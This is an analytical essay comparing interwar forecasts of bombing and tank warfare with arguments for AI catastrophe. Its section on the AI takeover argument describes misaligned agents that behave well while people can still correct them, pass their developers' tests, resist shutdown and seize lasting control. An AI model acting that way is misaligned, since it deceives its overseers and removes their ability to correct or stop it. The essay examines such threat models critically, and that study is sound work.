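# What interwar military forecasts got right and wrong, and what that says about arguments for AI catastrophe

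## The forecasts, the forecasters and the question

Between 1918 and 1939, military writers in Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to predict what tanks, bombers, aircraft carriers and submarines would do in the next great war. Only the submarine had been used in war on anything like the scale they had in mind, so they relied mostly on argument. The Second World War tested their forecasts. German armoured divisions broke through the French front in May 1940, much as a few writers had said such divisions could. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, but no population rose up and made its government surrender. Many airmen and politicians had expected a "knock-out blow", a sudden air attack that would defeat a country in days or weeks by breaking its people's will.

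People who argue today about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are also reasoning about a technology at a level of ability that nobody has yet seen in use. The historian Brett Holman has compared the Italian bombing theorist Giulio Douhet with believers in the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Because historians know how the interwar forecasts turned out, one can ask which features of the reasoning were associated with accuracy, and then look for those features in arguments about AI, both reassuring and alarming.

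### The forecasters

Douhet (1869–1930) was an artillery officer who took command of Italy's new air unit in 1912. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Douhet* (2011) recounts that he was court-martialed and sentenced to a year in prison for criticizing the army's leadership during the First World War. The army's disaster at Caporetto in 1917 then made him look right. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) argued that a fleet of bombers could win a war by itself. He is the purest advocate of strategic bombing, which means air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or population instead of its forces in the field.

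Hugh Trenchard commanded Britain's long-range bombers in France in 1918 and ran the Royal Air Force through the 1920s. According to Meilinger (1997), in *The Paths of Heaven*, he was convinced that attacks on industry would shatter civilian morale but never advocated bombing the population as such. Trenchard wrote little, while the American general William "Billy" Mitchell wrote five books and scores of newspaper pieces on air power.

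Among the tank's advocates, J.F.C. Fuller had been the chief staff officer of the British tank corps, and Basil Liddell Hart was an infantry captain who became a military journalist. Both wanted a mobile force built around tanks, with aircraft, artillery and motorised infantry in support, an approach soldiers call combined arms. Heinz Guderian, a German officer with a background in signals, helped build his country's armoured divisions and led a corps of them into France in 1940. In the Soviet Union, the staff officer Vladimir Triandafillov, who died in an air crash in 1931, worked out how an army might strike through the whole depth of an enemy's defences at once. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, later a marshal, championed the idea until Stalin had him shot in 1937.

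Each forecast should be judged separately from the man who made it, because the same man could be right about one weapon and wrong about another. Fuller's ideas about tanks hold up rather well, but he also wrote that bombing would turn a city into "one vast raving Bedlam".

### What the First World War had shown

British tanks first fought in September 1916. At Cambrai in November 1917 the British used 476 of them in the first massed tank attack. The Australian War Memorial's *Battle of Cambrai* says they tore a hole almost ten kilometres wide and six deep in the German line. Then the attack stalled. The reference publisher EBSCO puts the loss at 179 tanks, nearly two-thirds of them to mechanical failure (71) or ditching (43) and the other 65 to direct hits. Within three weeks German counterattacks had recovered most of the ground, or all of it according to the War Memorial.

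Amiens, in August 1918, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The Allies advanced 11 to 13 kilometres on the first day, according to The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens*. But *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (Blaber, 2015) found from the tank corps' records that of the 430 tanks that went in that morning, only 38 were in action on the fourth day. Staff officers reckoned that a heavy tank force could last about three days in battle. The corps' commander expected a Mark V, the newest heavy type, to run about 200 miles before key parts wore out. Infantry remained the main attacking force, with tanks assigned to support it.

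Sixteen armoured cars got through the line at Amiens and drove up to six kilometres beyond the main British objective, where, The Tank Museum notes, they caused panic out of all proportion to their number. There was little other evidence that fast vehicles in the rear could paralyse an army. The war had shown that tanks could break into a defended position, but people disagreed about whether they could keep going for a week beyond it.

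There was even less evidence on bombing. German airships and aeroplanes killed 1,413 people in Britain in the whole war. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) attributes 836 of those deaths to a year-long bomber campaign meant to break British morale. The worst raid, by 20 aircraft on London in June 1917, killed 162 people. *Counting corpses*, a post on the blog Airminded that draws on War Office statistics, reports that German warships killed 137 people and wounded 592 in a single bombardment of the English coast in December 1914. No calendar month of air raids caused as many casualties.

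The raids frightened Londoners, and by one estimate as many as 300,000 sheltered in Underground stations. But no sustained public campaign to end the war followed, and Jones finds evidence that people got used to the raids and worked out ways of coping. The crowds in the stations could therefore support either a pessimistic or an optimistic view of how civilians would respond to bombing. A government committee that began work in 1924 took the pessimistic view, and British planners later based their estimates of deaths in the next war on the wartime raids.

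In his official despatch on the bombing of Germany, published in the *Tenth Supplement to The London Gazette*, Trenchard (1919) reported that his force had dropped 550 tons of bombs in five months, about 220 of them on enemy airfields, with 109 machines missing. He also declared that the moral effect of bombing stood to the material effect "in a proportion of 20 to 1". He gave no calculation for this ratio and supported it with captured letters, which can show that some Germans were afraid but can hardly yield a number. After the Armistice, British and American teams surveyed the bombed sites. Williams (1999), in *Biplanes and Bombsights*, compared their findings with the Air Ministry's report of January 1920 and concluded that the real damage was far more modest than the ministry had claimed. Trenchard's own headquarters had written the wartime reports of results. The air force needed the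 moral effect because it had become the main justification for keeping a separate service.

### A forecast in five steps

Most of these predictions were argument-driven forecasts, meaning that they rested mainly on reasoning about how a weapon should work, because nobody had yet used it at the scale in question. Douhet would have disliked the label, since he said that he did not prophesy and only reasoned from "verifiable data". Albright (1972), in *Forecasts of Future War*, replies that the war had given the air enthusiasts little evidence and that their theory rested on several untested assumptions. That seems right, and Douhet's reasoning about the town of Treviso is an example. Austro-Hungarian aircraft dropped roughly 75 tons of bombs on it in 32 raids over two and a half years, and Douhet counted 30 civilian dead. He inferred that the same tonnage in a single day, with the right mix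 of explosive, incendiary and gas, would have destroyed the town and nearly everyone in it. This may have been a reasonable guess, but he had only observed a town that survived its bombing and had to argue for the rest.

A forecast of this kind is easier to judge one step at a time. Any account of how a new weapon or danger leads to a bad outcome, which people in AI safety call a threat model, has five steps: capability, delivery, direct effect, response and outcome. Douhet's prediction of an air attack on a country's cities contains all five.

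He based his forecast on an aeroplane that could carry two tons of bombs, and he said such aeroplanes already existed. A squadron of ten would carry 20 tons, half metal casing and half active material.

Delivery meant getting the bombs to the right place, and Douhet thought nothing could stop the bombers. He reasoned that an attacker could send his whole force against any one of, say, twenty targets, so a defender would need an equal force at each, or twenty times the attacker's strength in total. He concluded that aerial warfare "admits of no defense, only offense". He also assumed that crews at 3,000 metres could spread their bombs evenly over the target.

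To estimate the direct effect of bombing, Douhet supposed that 100 kilograms of active material destroyed everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has ten times that radius and a hundred times the area, so it needs a hundred times the material, or ten tons, which is what one squadron carries. With 1,000 bombers, half of them flying on any day, an air force could send out 50 squadrons and wipe out 50 such circles daily. The multiplication is correct, but Albright notes that Douhet greatly overrated the explosive and implied almost perfect accuracy. The 50 squadrons would also drop 1,000 tons a day, nearly twice what Trenchard's force had managed in five months.

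Douhet's calculations stop at the response step, where he instead asks the reader to imagine the people of a burning, gassed city and those who expect their own cities to be next. He describes them fleeing to the countryside while public order and production collapse. His evidence is a panic at Brescia that began when a mourner at a funeral for bombing victims mistook a bird for an aeroplane.

The people rise up and demand an end to the war before their army and navy have time to mobilise.

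Pixley (2005), in *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy*, counts six appeals to "mathematical certainty" in Douhet's book. Any certainty belonged to the arithmetic in the middle steps of his forecast, but Douhet extended it to the last step, which depended on how crowds would behave. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have held, should give the whole chain about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The outcome itself may be more likely than that, because a different chain of events could also lead to it. Refuting one step of Douhet's forecast therefore defeats that forecast but doesn't prove that bombing could never win a war.

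### The argument for AI takeover

The standard argument for AI catastrophe begins with companies trying to build agents, AI systems that pursue goals through long series of actions with little supervision. These agents may come to surpass people at the skills that bring power, such as research, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Developers train an agent by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them rather than by specifying its aims directly. This may lead to misalignment, in which the agent pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend.

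A misaligned system could be dangerous without being hostile. The argument here relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources, influence and survival. An agent built to prove theorems and an agent built to sell insurance could both do more with extra computers, and neither could do anything if someone switched it off. Such an agent would also have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. If enough capable systems act on these incentives and nobody stops them in time, people lose control. AI takeover means that the systems gain lasting control against human wishes, and human extinction is one form it might take.

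The same five steps are there.

| Step | Douhet's forecast | The argument for AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Aeroplanes carry two tons of bombs each | AI agents surpass people at the skills that bring power |
| Delivery | Bombers reach the cities because no defence works | Misaligned systems pass their developers' tests and get access to computers, money and people |
| Direct effect | Explosives, fire and gas destroy whole districts | The systems gather resources and influence, and resist shutdown |
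| Response | Civilians panic and public order breaks down | Developers and governments notice too late or fail to act together |
| Outcome | The nation surrenders | AI systems hold lasting control |

The comparison is loose in the second row. Interwar writers did not have to argue that bombers would choose their own targets, but those who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe have to explain where the harmful aim comes from as well as how it gets past the safeguards. There is now evidence for some steps in their argument, although nobody has observed the whole sequence.

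Reassuring forecasts have steps too. A person who expects no AI takeover usually believes that one of the five steps will fail, for example because abilities will level off, testing will catch a misaligned system, or people will turn it off. Each of these is a claim about the future and may rest on argument just as much as the claim it opposes. Douhet had opponents who were also extrapolating. Albright writes that most military authorities took the bomber's poor showing in the war as proof that it would strike no decisive blow for a long time to come.

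### What counts as a hit

A forecast counts as a hit only if it came true as its author stated it. The rule is strict because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. A reader who knows how the war went can find a prediction of it in almost any book that is vague enough.

This report scores each forecast's direction, size and timing separately. Meilinger, for example, lists Douhet's belief that bombing would have great psychological effects among the ideas that "have proven accurate", but a few lines later he says that Douhet grossly overestimated those effects. An admirer could quote the first judgement and a critic the second, but the two are consistent if the first is about direction and the second about size.

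Mitchell took the risk of setting a deadline. He forecast in 1919 that within ten years a nation that won control of the air could dictate peace to the United States. He was wrong about the timing, because in 1929 no foreign bomber could carry a useful load across the Atlantic and return. The early books of Fuller and Liddell Hart set no time frame, so they cannot be scored on timing.

Later inventions do not make a forecast correct either. Douhet calculated what a fleet of 1921 aircraft could do with ordinary explosives, incendiaries and gas, and he was wrong. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1952 that the atomic bomb had since made up for Douhet's gravest error, because one bomb could do what Douhet had expected of a fleet. This is fair as a remark about how useful Douhet's ideas were after 1945.

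Gas is harder to judge, but it counts as a failed forecast. Douhet wrote that future wars would be total and treated the use of gas as a matter of course, yet neither side dropped it on cities in the Second World War. His defenders say that his theory therefore never got a proper trial, but the forecast would count as untested only if he had made it conditional on the belligerents using gas.

The same standards apply to forecasts that little will change. Pixley points out that Douhet, in his last work, predicted that the next war on land would look much like the previous one because armies had not changed in any way that mattered. This was his most cautious forecast about the coming war, and events in 1940 showed that it had the direction wrong.

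## How British planners calculated air-raid deaths

Douhet left readers to imagine the number of deaths, but British officials needed an estimate to order hospital beds and coffins. In 1924 the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, advised the government to expect 50 casualties, killed and injured combined, for every ton of bombs that fell on a crowded city. This kind of fixed ratio is called a casualty multiplier, and official estimates of it stayed at 50 or more for the next sixteen years. *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces the figure from its origin to its test in the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41.

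### Fifty casualties per ton

German airships and aeroplanes dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. To estimate casualties in a large city, the Air Staff used only the aeroplane raids on London. Two daylight raids had caused 121 casualties per ton and sixteen night raids had caused 52 per ton, according to Titmuss's opening chapter, *The Expected Attack*. The Air Staff rounded the night figure down to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

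The night figure of about 52 casualties per ton comes from dividing the 1,088 casualties of the sixteen raids (270 killed and 818 injured) by the 21 tons of bombs that the Air Staff believed the Germans had dropped. Titmuss criticises nearly every part of this calculation in a long footnote to his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The official history of the air war later put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. British anti-aircraft shells falling back on the city had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter in the East End had caused another 28. Without those two groups, and with the later weight, the rate is 38 per ton (930 / 24.5). Even this lower rate depends on a few bad nights, since two raids accounted for over 40% of the casualties. One disaster at a printing works in Long Acre killed 38 people and injured 85.

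The Air Staff did not choose the highest casualty rate they could have. They expected three-quarters of the bombs to fall by day, and weighting their own day and night rates accordingly would have given about 104 casualties per ton. The day rate was itself unreliable, because one of their calculations used 532 injured for the raid of 13 June 1917, when the correct number, which Jones gives, was 432.

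The small sample was a worse problem. The rate came from only 21 tons of bombs, and later planners applied it to tens of thousands of tons.

### The same rate, heavier attacks

In 1924 the Air Staff thought an enemy could drop 100 tons of bombs on London in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next 24 and 50 a day after that. Over thirty days, that comes to 1,575 tons, or 78,750 casualties at 50 casualties per ton. The government's committee on air-raid precautions predicted nearly 80,000 casualties for the first month, according to Airminded's *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*, a review of Barry Powers's book on British air strategy.

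The expected weight of attack then rose with the German air force. In 1934 the chief of the Air Staff thought that Germany might manage 150 tons a day by 1942. In 1937 the Air Staff raised the figure to 644 tons and brought the date forward to April 1939. They started from 1,710 bombers able to drop 2,250 tons a day, assumed a third would be sent to France, and then allowed for British fighters and guns, bad weather and forced landings. They also allowed for an opening blow of 3,500 tons in 24 hours, about one and a half times what they thought the whole bomber force could drop in a day, on the ground that Germans loved the "Kolossal". By March 1939 the Air Ministry was telling the Ministry of Health to expect an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight.

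At 50 casualties per ton, the 1924 forecast of 50 tons of bombs a day meant 2,500 casualties a day, and the later forecast of 644 tons meant about 32,000. The prediction grew thirteenfold because the expected tonnage did, without any new evidence about how many casualties a ton of bombs causes.

The best-known total comes from 1937, when the Committee of Imperial Defence, in which ministers and service chiefs planned for war, wanted to estimate the cost of compensating civilians. It assumed that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. The ratio of one death to two injuries came from the Air Staff in 1924. At 50 casualties per ton of bombs, 1.8 million casualties implies 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day, slightly below the Air Staff's figure at the time. The committee had in effect scaled up the sixteen night raids by a factor of about 1,700.

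The casualty rate per ton could not stay fixed over such a range. Greater London, which planners expected to be the main target, had about nine million people. At the planners' rate, if all the bombs had fallen there, a fifth of the population would have been dead or injured within 60 days, and many of the rest would have left. Each further ton would have fallen on fewer people, so the rate had to decline. This was Titmuss's first objection to a fixed rate.

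He also found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of 50 came from. The people who had produced it understood that it was speculative, and their job was to consider the worst that might happen. But the civil departments came to treat this worst case as the expected case. The Ministry of Health, which was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's figure, used it to calculate that it needed between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month.

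### Barcelona, March 1938

British planners could check the rate against bombing in the Spanish Civil War. Between 16 and 18 March 1938, Italian aircraft fighting for Franco bombed Barcelona on and off for about 41 hours. London received reports of 42 tons of bombs and 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 dead. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department took this as 72 casualties per ton (3,000 / 42 ≈ 71). It divided the 72 into 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured, though it had no evidence for how to split the injured. From late 1938 it used these numbers to decide how many first-aid and rescue parties the country needed.

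The reported total was probably too high, though not wildly so. The city's own civil defence board counted at least 551 dead and 1,151 wounded, according to Barcelona City Council's *The aerial bombing of Barcelona, 1936-1939. We want peace, not oblivion*. With the council's figure of 44 tonnes of bombs, that is 39 casualties per ton. The council also cites more recent studies that put the toll at roughly 1,000 dead and between 1,500 and 2,000 wounded, or 57 to 68 per ton. The Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Italian Fascists Bombard Barcelona* gives 50 tons, 979 dead and 1,500 wounded, or 50 per ton. The sample also included a freak event on 17 March, when a bomb hit a lorry full of explosives and destroyed almost an entire side of a city block, according to Barcelona Metropolitan's *Barcelona bombings during the Spanish Civil War*.

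The Home Office's larger mistake was to generalise from the worst three days of a long campaign. About the middle of 1939 it received figures for nearly the whole war, when 730 tons of bombs had caused 17.2 casualties per ton (3.5 killed and 13.7 injured). Without the March raids, the average was about 14, so a ton dropped in those three days had killed or injured about five times as many people as a ton dropped at other times. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether other ministries saw the new figures or what anyone concluded from them.

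Some of this evidence was public. *Beating the Bomber*, a newspaper report from February 1939, describes a talk to British structural engineers by Cyril Helsby, who had studied Barcelona's defences. He said it now took half a ton of explosive to kill one person there, and he credited air-raid precautions. That is two deaths per ton, while the Home Office was planning for 24.

Critics of the government did no better. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had been through air raids in Spain and thought the official precautions inadequate. In *A.R.P.*, Haldane (1938) estimated that 15 tons of high explosive would cause 600 casualties (40 per ton) on the figures for 1917–18, and probably 1,500 (100 per ton) on those for Barcelona. In a pamphlet of June 1939, the Air Raid Defence League forecast at least 200,000 casualties from 3,000 tons, or 67 per ton. Haldane and the Home Office were drawing on the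 same handful of raids, so their agreement gave little reason to think the number was about right.

### What the bombs did

In his chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the forecasts with what happened.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Length of attack | 60 days | 2,019 days from first bomb to last |
| Weight of bombs | 36,000 tons (implied) | About 71,000 tons |
| Killed | 600,000 | About 60,000 |
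| Injured | 1,200,000 | About 235,000 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | About 4 nationally, 15 to 20 in large cities |

The Germans dropped twice the forecast weight of bombs but caused a sixth of the forecast casualties. In large cities, the planners expected 50 casualties per ton, about three times the true figure of 15 to 20. They were also wrong about where the bombs would fall. Only about 8,200 of the roughly 57,000 tons dropped by the end of 1941 landed in the London region. Across the whole country, a ton caused about four casualties, a quarter of the big-city rate. Together, the two errors made the forecast of casualties per ton about twelve times too high. Because twice the expected weight of bombs fell, the forecast of total casualties was about six times too high.

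This breakdown is rough because the city rate covers night raids by piloted aircraft, while the national totals include flying bombs and rockets. The tonnage is also uncertain. Titmuss notes in an appendix that, for seven heavy raids, the Germans claimed 2.7 times the tonnage the British estimated. If the Germans were right, each ton did even less harm and the multiplier was even further from the true rate.

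The planners' forecast of deaths was less accurate than their forecast of casualties. They expected 50 casualties per ton of bombs and assumed a third would die, which gives about 17 deaths per ton. The Barcelona revision raised this to 24. In fact about one casualty in five died, and a ton of bombs killed four or five people in large British cities.

They were furthest out on tempo. In the whole of 1940 the Germans dropped 34,870 tons on Britain, slightly less than the planners had allotted to 60 days. The Air Ministry had expected almost 10,000 tons on London in a fortnight, and piloted aircraft did not drop that much on London in the entire war. The largest tonnage that the Germans claimed for any one day was 1,184, a third of the feared opening blow. Oddly, the oldest forecast came closest. London received something like 30 tons a day over the nine months of the Blitz, compared with the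 50 a day forecast in 1924 and the 700 forecast in 1939. (The later figure was only for the opening weeks, when planners expected the attack to be heaviest.)

In *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008), Brett Holman combined the most pessimistic official assumptions: 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day for the rest of a 60-day attack, and 48 people killed or seriously injured per ton. He calculated 168,000 deaths and serious injuries on the first day and more than two million in two months. The predicted attack was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz but only about ten times as destructive as the whole war's bombing, because the real casualties were spread over more than five years.

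The multiplier of 50 casualties per ton may have been closer to right for faster attacks, but probably not by much. A defender could say that nobody ever tested it at the pace its users had in mind. Douhet made a similar argument about Treviso, where gaps between raids had given people time to put out the fires. The concentrated attack on Barcelona did have an unusually high casualty rate. But about 330 bombers attacked Coventry in a single night in November 1940, and the rate there was about 16 per ton, much like Birmingham's. A faster attack would also have emptied the cities faster.

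### Why the rate was too high

Titmuss offers several reasons for the gap. The government's precautions worked, and the Germans did not attack at the outbreak of war. Officials had accepted the evidence of 1917–18 uncritically and had little research on high explosives to set against it. People also exaggerated what bombing could do and overrated the German air force. Overrating the air force can explain why fewer bombs fell than expected, but not how many people each bomb hurt. The year's delay affected that casualty rate only by giving Britain more time to prepare.

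Casualties per ton of bombs depended heavily on population density. In the London region in early 1941, a ton caused 2.9 casualties in areas with fewer than five people per acre and about 20 in areas with more than forty. Moving people even a few miles out, or dispersing them among household shelters, therefore changed the casualty rate, which the planners had treated as constant. The German switch to night bombing explains much less of the gap between forecast and actual casualties. Day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, which would raise the city rate to between 22 and 30, and the planners' figure of 50 per ton was itself based on night raids.

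By 1936 government chemists had studied gas for years, but hardly anyone had studied the effects of explosive bombs, because ministers would not pay for it. In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, used new experimental data to forecast what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, and happened to choose Coventry as their example. A government publication of 1947 said that the German raid on Coventry that November had "exactly confirmed" their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that the Germans sent 330 bombers and dropped half the bombs that Bernal had assumed. If the totals matched, each bomb did about twice the harm predicted, and the two errors cancelled out. The forecast was still better than the Air Staff's, but it did not mention people who would lose their homes.

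### Houses and the homeless

The planners used another multiplier for property damage. Air raids in the First World War had caused £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs over the whole war and £35,000 per ton in the twelve months to May 1918. A committee chose the higher figure and warned of £550 million of damage in the first three weeks, about a twentieth of the value of all the buildings in Britain and their contents. Another committee expected the first year of a major war to destroy at least 500,000 houses and substantially damage one to two million more.

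By the end of May 1944, bombing had destroyed about 175,000 houses, made 201,000 temporarily uninhabitable and damaged some three million less seriously, though perhaps a quarter of the damaged houses were counted twice. The planners had forecast far too many destroyed houses. But the total number of houses hit was at least as large as they had predicted, even though the attack was lighter, and Titmuss concludes that they had underestimated the damage per ton. This comparison is less exact than the one for casualties, because a house counted as damaged in 1944 might not have met the committee's standard of "substantially" damaged.

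His figures for London in the autumn of 1940 are better evidence of what the planners had missed. On average, a ton of high explosive destroyed ten houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. It put about 115 people out of their homes, 35 of them permanently, and killed or injured between 15 and 20. By June 1941, about 2,250,000 people had lost their homes, at least temporarily. The scale of the problem surprised the authorities, although Titmuss thought they could have foreseen it from material available before the war.

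### Douhet's sum

The London figures also provide a check on Douhet's arithmetic. He expected 20 tons of bombs to destroy a circle 500 metres across, or about 48 acres. At forty people to the acre, about 1,900 people would have lived there. If all of them became casualties, the rate would be about 97 per ton, twice the British multiplier and five times the rate recorded in London districts of about that density.

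Douhet was much closer on buildings than on deaths. London had about four people to a house, so his circle would have contained fewer than 500 houses. At the rates of damage in autumn 1940, 20 tons of bombs would have destroyed 200 of them and made the rest temporarily uninhabitable. This assumes, as Douhet did, that the bombs fell evenly and seldom hit the same house twice.

Douhet's own figures for Treviso give a much lower rate of about one casualty per ton, including the 50 wounded. The town had evacuated its people after the first raids, so that rate is as unrepresentative of a surprise attack as London's rate of 52 was of a long campaign.

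Douhet also counted on gas to keep firefighters away from the burning districts. Haldane tested such claims against an accident in Hamburg in May 1928, when a tank holding 11 tons of phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, burst in the docks. About 300 people went to hospital and ten died. Aircraft would have needed about 15 tons of bombs to deliver that much gas, and Haldane reckoned that the same weight of high explosive would be perhaps fifty times as deadly. He acknowledged that the toll would have been much greater if a southerly breeze had carried the cloud into the main part of the city.

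## Whether the bomber would get through: the missing countermeasure

Every forecast of deaths based on a rate per ton of bombs also depended on how many tons would arrive. Douhet and many British politicians expected nearly all of them to. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who led the Conservative Party, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued for this claim in the speech, which Airminded (2007) transcribed in full from *The Times*, but people usually quote only that line.

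### Why defence looked hopeless

Baldwin argued that bombers would get through because the sky was too large to defend. They would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector around a town would contain between ten and several hundred cubic miles of air. He asked MPs to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog and work out how many fighters it would take to catch a few aircraft crossing it. Douhet had reached the same conclusion from the number of targets a defender would have to guard at once. Both arguments depend on the defender not knowing where the bombers are, since a defender who knows can send one force to the right place.

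As bombers got faster, defenders had to detect them earlier. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence, explains that in 1918 fighters could take off when raiders crossed the coast and still hope to meet them before they reached their target. Bombers then doubled their speed. The zone where British fighters were supposed to intercept them began 35 miles inland and was 15 miles deep. A bomber took 23 minutes to reach it at 90 miles an hour, but less than 12 at 180. According to Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, the Bristol Bulldog, a British fighter of 1929, needed 14½ minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. Even if its pilot took off the moment the bombers crossed the coast, bombers flying at that height at 180 miles an hour would be more than halfway through the zone before he reached them. He might then be unable to catch them, because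 some bombers were as fast as fighters. The Fairey Fox, a British bomber, had outpaced the fighters sent after it, and in the 1930s the Hawker Hart was at least as fast as most British fighters.

The defenders needed earlier warning, and nobody knew how to provide it. The army built concrete "sound mirrors", up to 200 feet long, to pick up distant engines, but the results were disappointing. Researchers also considered detecting engine heat, the electrical effects of ignition and disturbances in a magnetic field, and found serious faults in every method. Without earlier warning, fighters would have had to patrol constantly, which would soon have exhausted the squadrons. The official history concludes that Baldwin "had reason on his side".

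Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, taught that bombers flying high and fast in close formation could protect one another with their machine guns and would not need fighter escorts. When the B-17 Flying Fortress first flew in 1935, it was about as fast as the army's standard fighter. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, objected that ground observers with telephones could give fighters the warning they needed, but he lost the argument.

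### What the air exercises showed

Britain already had part of an answer. In 1923 planners revived the system that had defended London in 1917–18, in which observers reported raids by telephone to a headquarters that controlled fighters, guns and searchlights. The air force tested it in regular exercises. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* reports that the defenders intercepted half the raids in 1927 and did better later. The table combines its figures for 1928 and 1931 with those in two press reports, *Air Raid Experiments* for 1934 and Dominion's *London Air Defence* (1935).

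| Year | Intercepted by day | Intercepted by night |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 48 of 57 raids | no figure |
| 1931 | 83% of raids | 46% of raids |
| 1934 | 7 of 9 squadrons | 29 of 40 raids |
| 1935 | 14 of 16 squadrons | 11 of 30 raids |

Alexander thinks Baldwin was being disingenuous, given these results. But an interception in an exercise meant only that fighters had found the bombers, and umpires had to guess what would have happened next. In the First World War the defences had brought down about one in twenty of the aircraft that came within their reach, according to *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, another chapter of the official history. The weather could also favour the attacker. According to the official report on the 1934 exercises, a real enemy would choose misty nights, and bombers once "hit" Marble Arch in central London while mist kept the fighters on the ground.

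The exercise of 1930 gave a much worse result for the defence. An officer who took part described it in *Some Lessons of the Air Exercises 1930*. In earlier large exercises the attackers had flown to a timetable, but this time both commanders could do as they liked. Three fighter squadrons that waited on the ground for warnings made almost no interceptions, while three on the other side that flew constant patrols over a short line made more than fifty. But the imaginary countries had hardly any telephones, and warnings had to travel by radio, often in code. A year later, with the real network around London, fighters waiting on the ground intercepted most of the daylight raids. The difference suggests that the quality of the warning mattered more than the quality of the aircraft. The officer drew a similar lesson, writing that fighters would have to patrol continuously "unless very rapid and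 accurate raid warnings can be organised".

Baldwin's famous line was defensible if he meant only that some bombers would arrive, because some did in every exercise. He went too far when he said that no expert in Europe believed the defenders could catch them. In 1923 Trenchard's own senior officers had persuaded him to plan for 17 fighter squadrons instead of 13. The *Daily Telegraph*'s correspondent also went too far in 1927. *Britain's Air Defences*, a newspaper report on that year's exercises, quotes him as saying that raiders would get through any defence "humanly contrivable". Of six raids described in the same report, two reached their targets without meeting a fighter, two failed because of the weather, and umpires ruled that fighters had destroyed the other two.

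### From radio echo to interception

In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, arranged for Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of research, to see a sound mirror at work. A passing milk cart ruined the demonstration. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, Rowe then read through the ministry's files on air defence and warned his superior, H. E. Wimperis, that Britain would lose a major war unless someone discovered something new. The ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard.

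Wimperis also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew, like the "death ray" of popular fiction. Watson-Watt replied that they could not. But he was already measuring the height of an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere by timing radio echoes from it, and he thought aircraft might return echoes too. On 26 February 1935 his team set up a receiver near the Daventry radio station, and a bomber flew back and forth through the station's beam. The team detected it on three of four runs, at up to eight miles. By July they could easily track aircraft out to 25 miles, and by the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a chain along the coast.

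In the finished system, a station sent out a short pulse of radio waves, and an aircraft reflected a little of it. Radio waves travel 186 miles in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that returned after that time came from an aircraft 93 miles away. Operators worked out the bearing and height by comparing the signal in different aerials, and they judged the number of aircraft from the look of the echo. They telephoned their readings to a "filter room" at the headquarters of Fighter Command, where staff merged reports from neighbouring stations into a single track and picked out the British aircraft. The stations faced out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps followed the raid by eye and ear once it crossed the coast.

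The tracks then went to regional commanders, who chose the squadrons, and to local "sector" controllers. Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* describes how the sector controllers ordered the fighters into the air. Each controller steered his fighters by radio, using a rule Tizard had suggested during trials in 1936. The controller drew a line from the fighters to the bombers. If the bombers' course made an angle of 40 degrees with that line, he sent the fighters off at 40 degrees on the same side. The two courses and the line formed a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed would meet at its tip, and faster fighters would get there first. The leading pilot took over when he saw the enemy.

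With this system, defenders no longer had to search the cubic miles of sky Baldwin had described. If they detected bombers 80 miles from the coast flying at 200 miles an hour, they had 24 minutes before the raid reached it. The Hurricane and Spitfire, which entered service in 1937 and 1938, were also clearly faster than the German bombers of 1940.

The public could not follow any of this. In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether better defences had proved his 1932 claim wrong. According to UK Parliament's *Air Defence*, Baldwin acknowledged "valuable progress" but refused to give details. When the MP asked about press stories of an "invisible curtain" against aircraft, Baldwin advised the House to treat them "with great reserve". Anyone judging the old argument from public evidence would have had little reason to change their mind.

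### Bombing by day

The Royal Air Force was the first to learn how vulnerable unescorted bomber formations were to modern fighters. On 18 December 1939, it lost 12 of 22 Wellington bombers after German fighters, directed with the help of radar, intercepted them off the German coast. Bomber Command soon began flying most of its operations at night.

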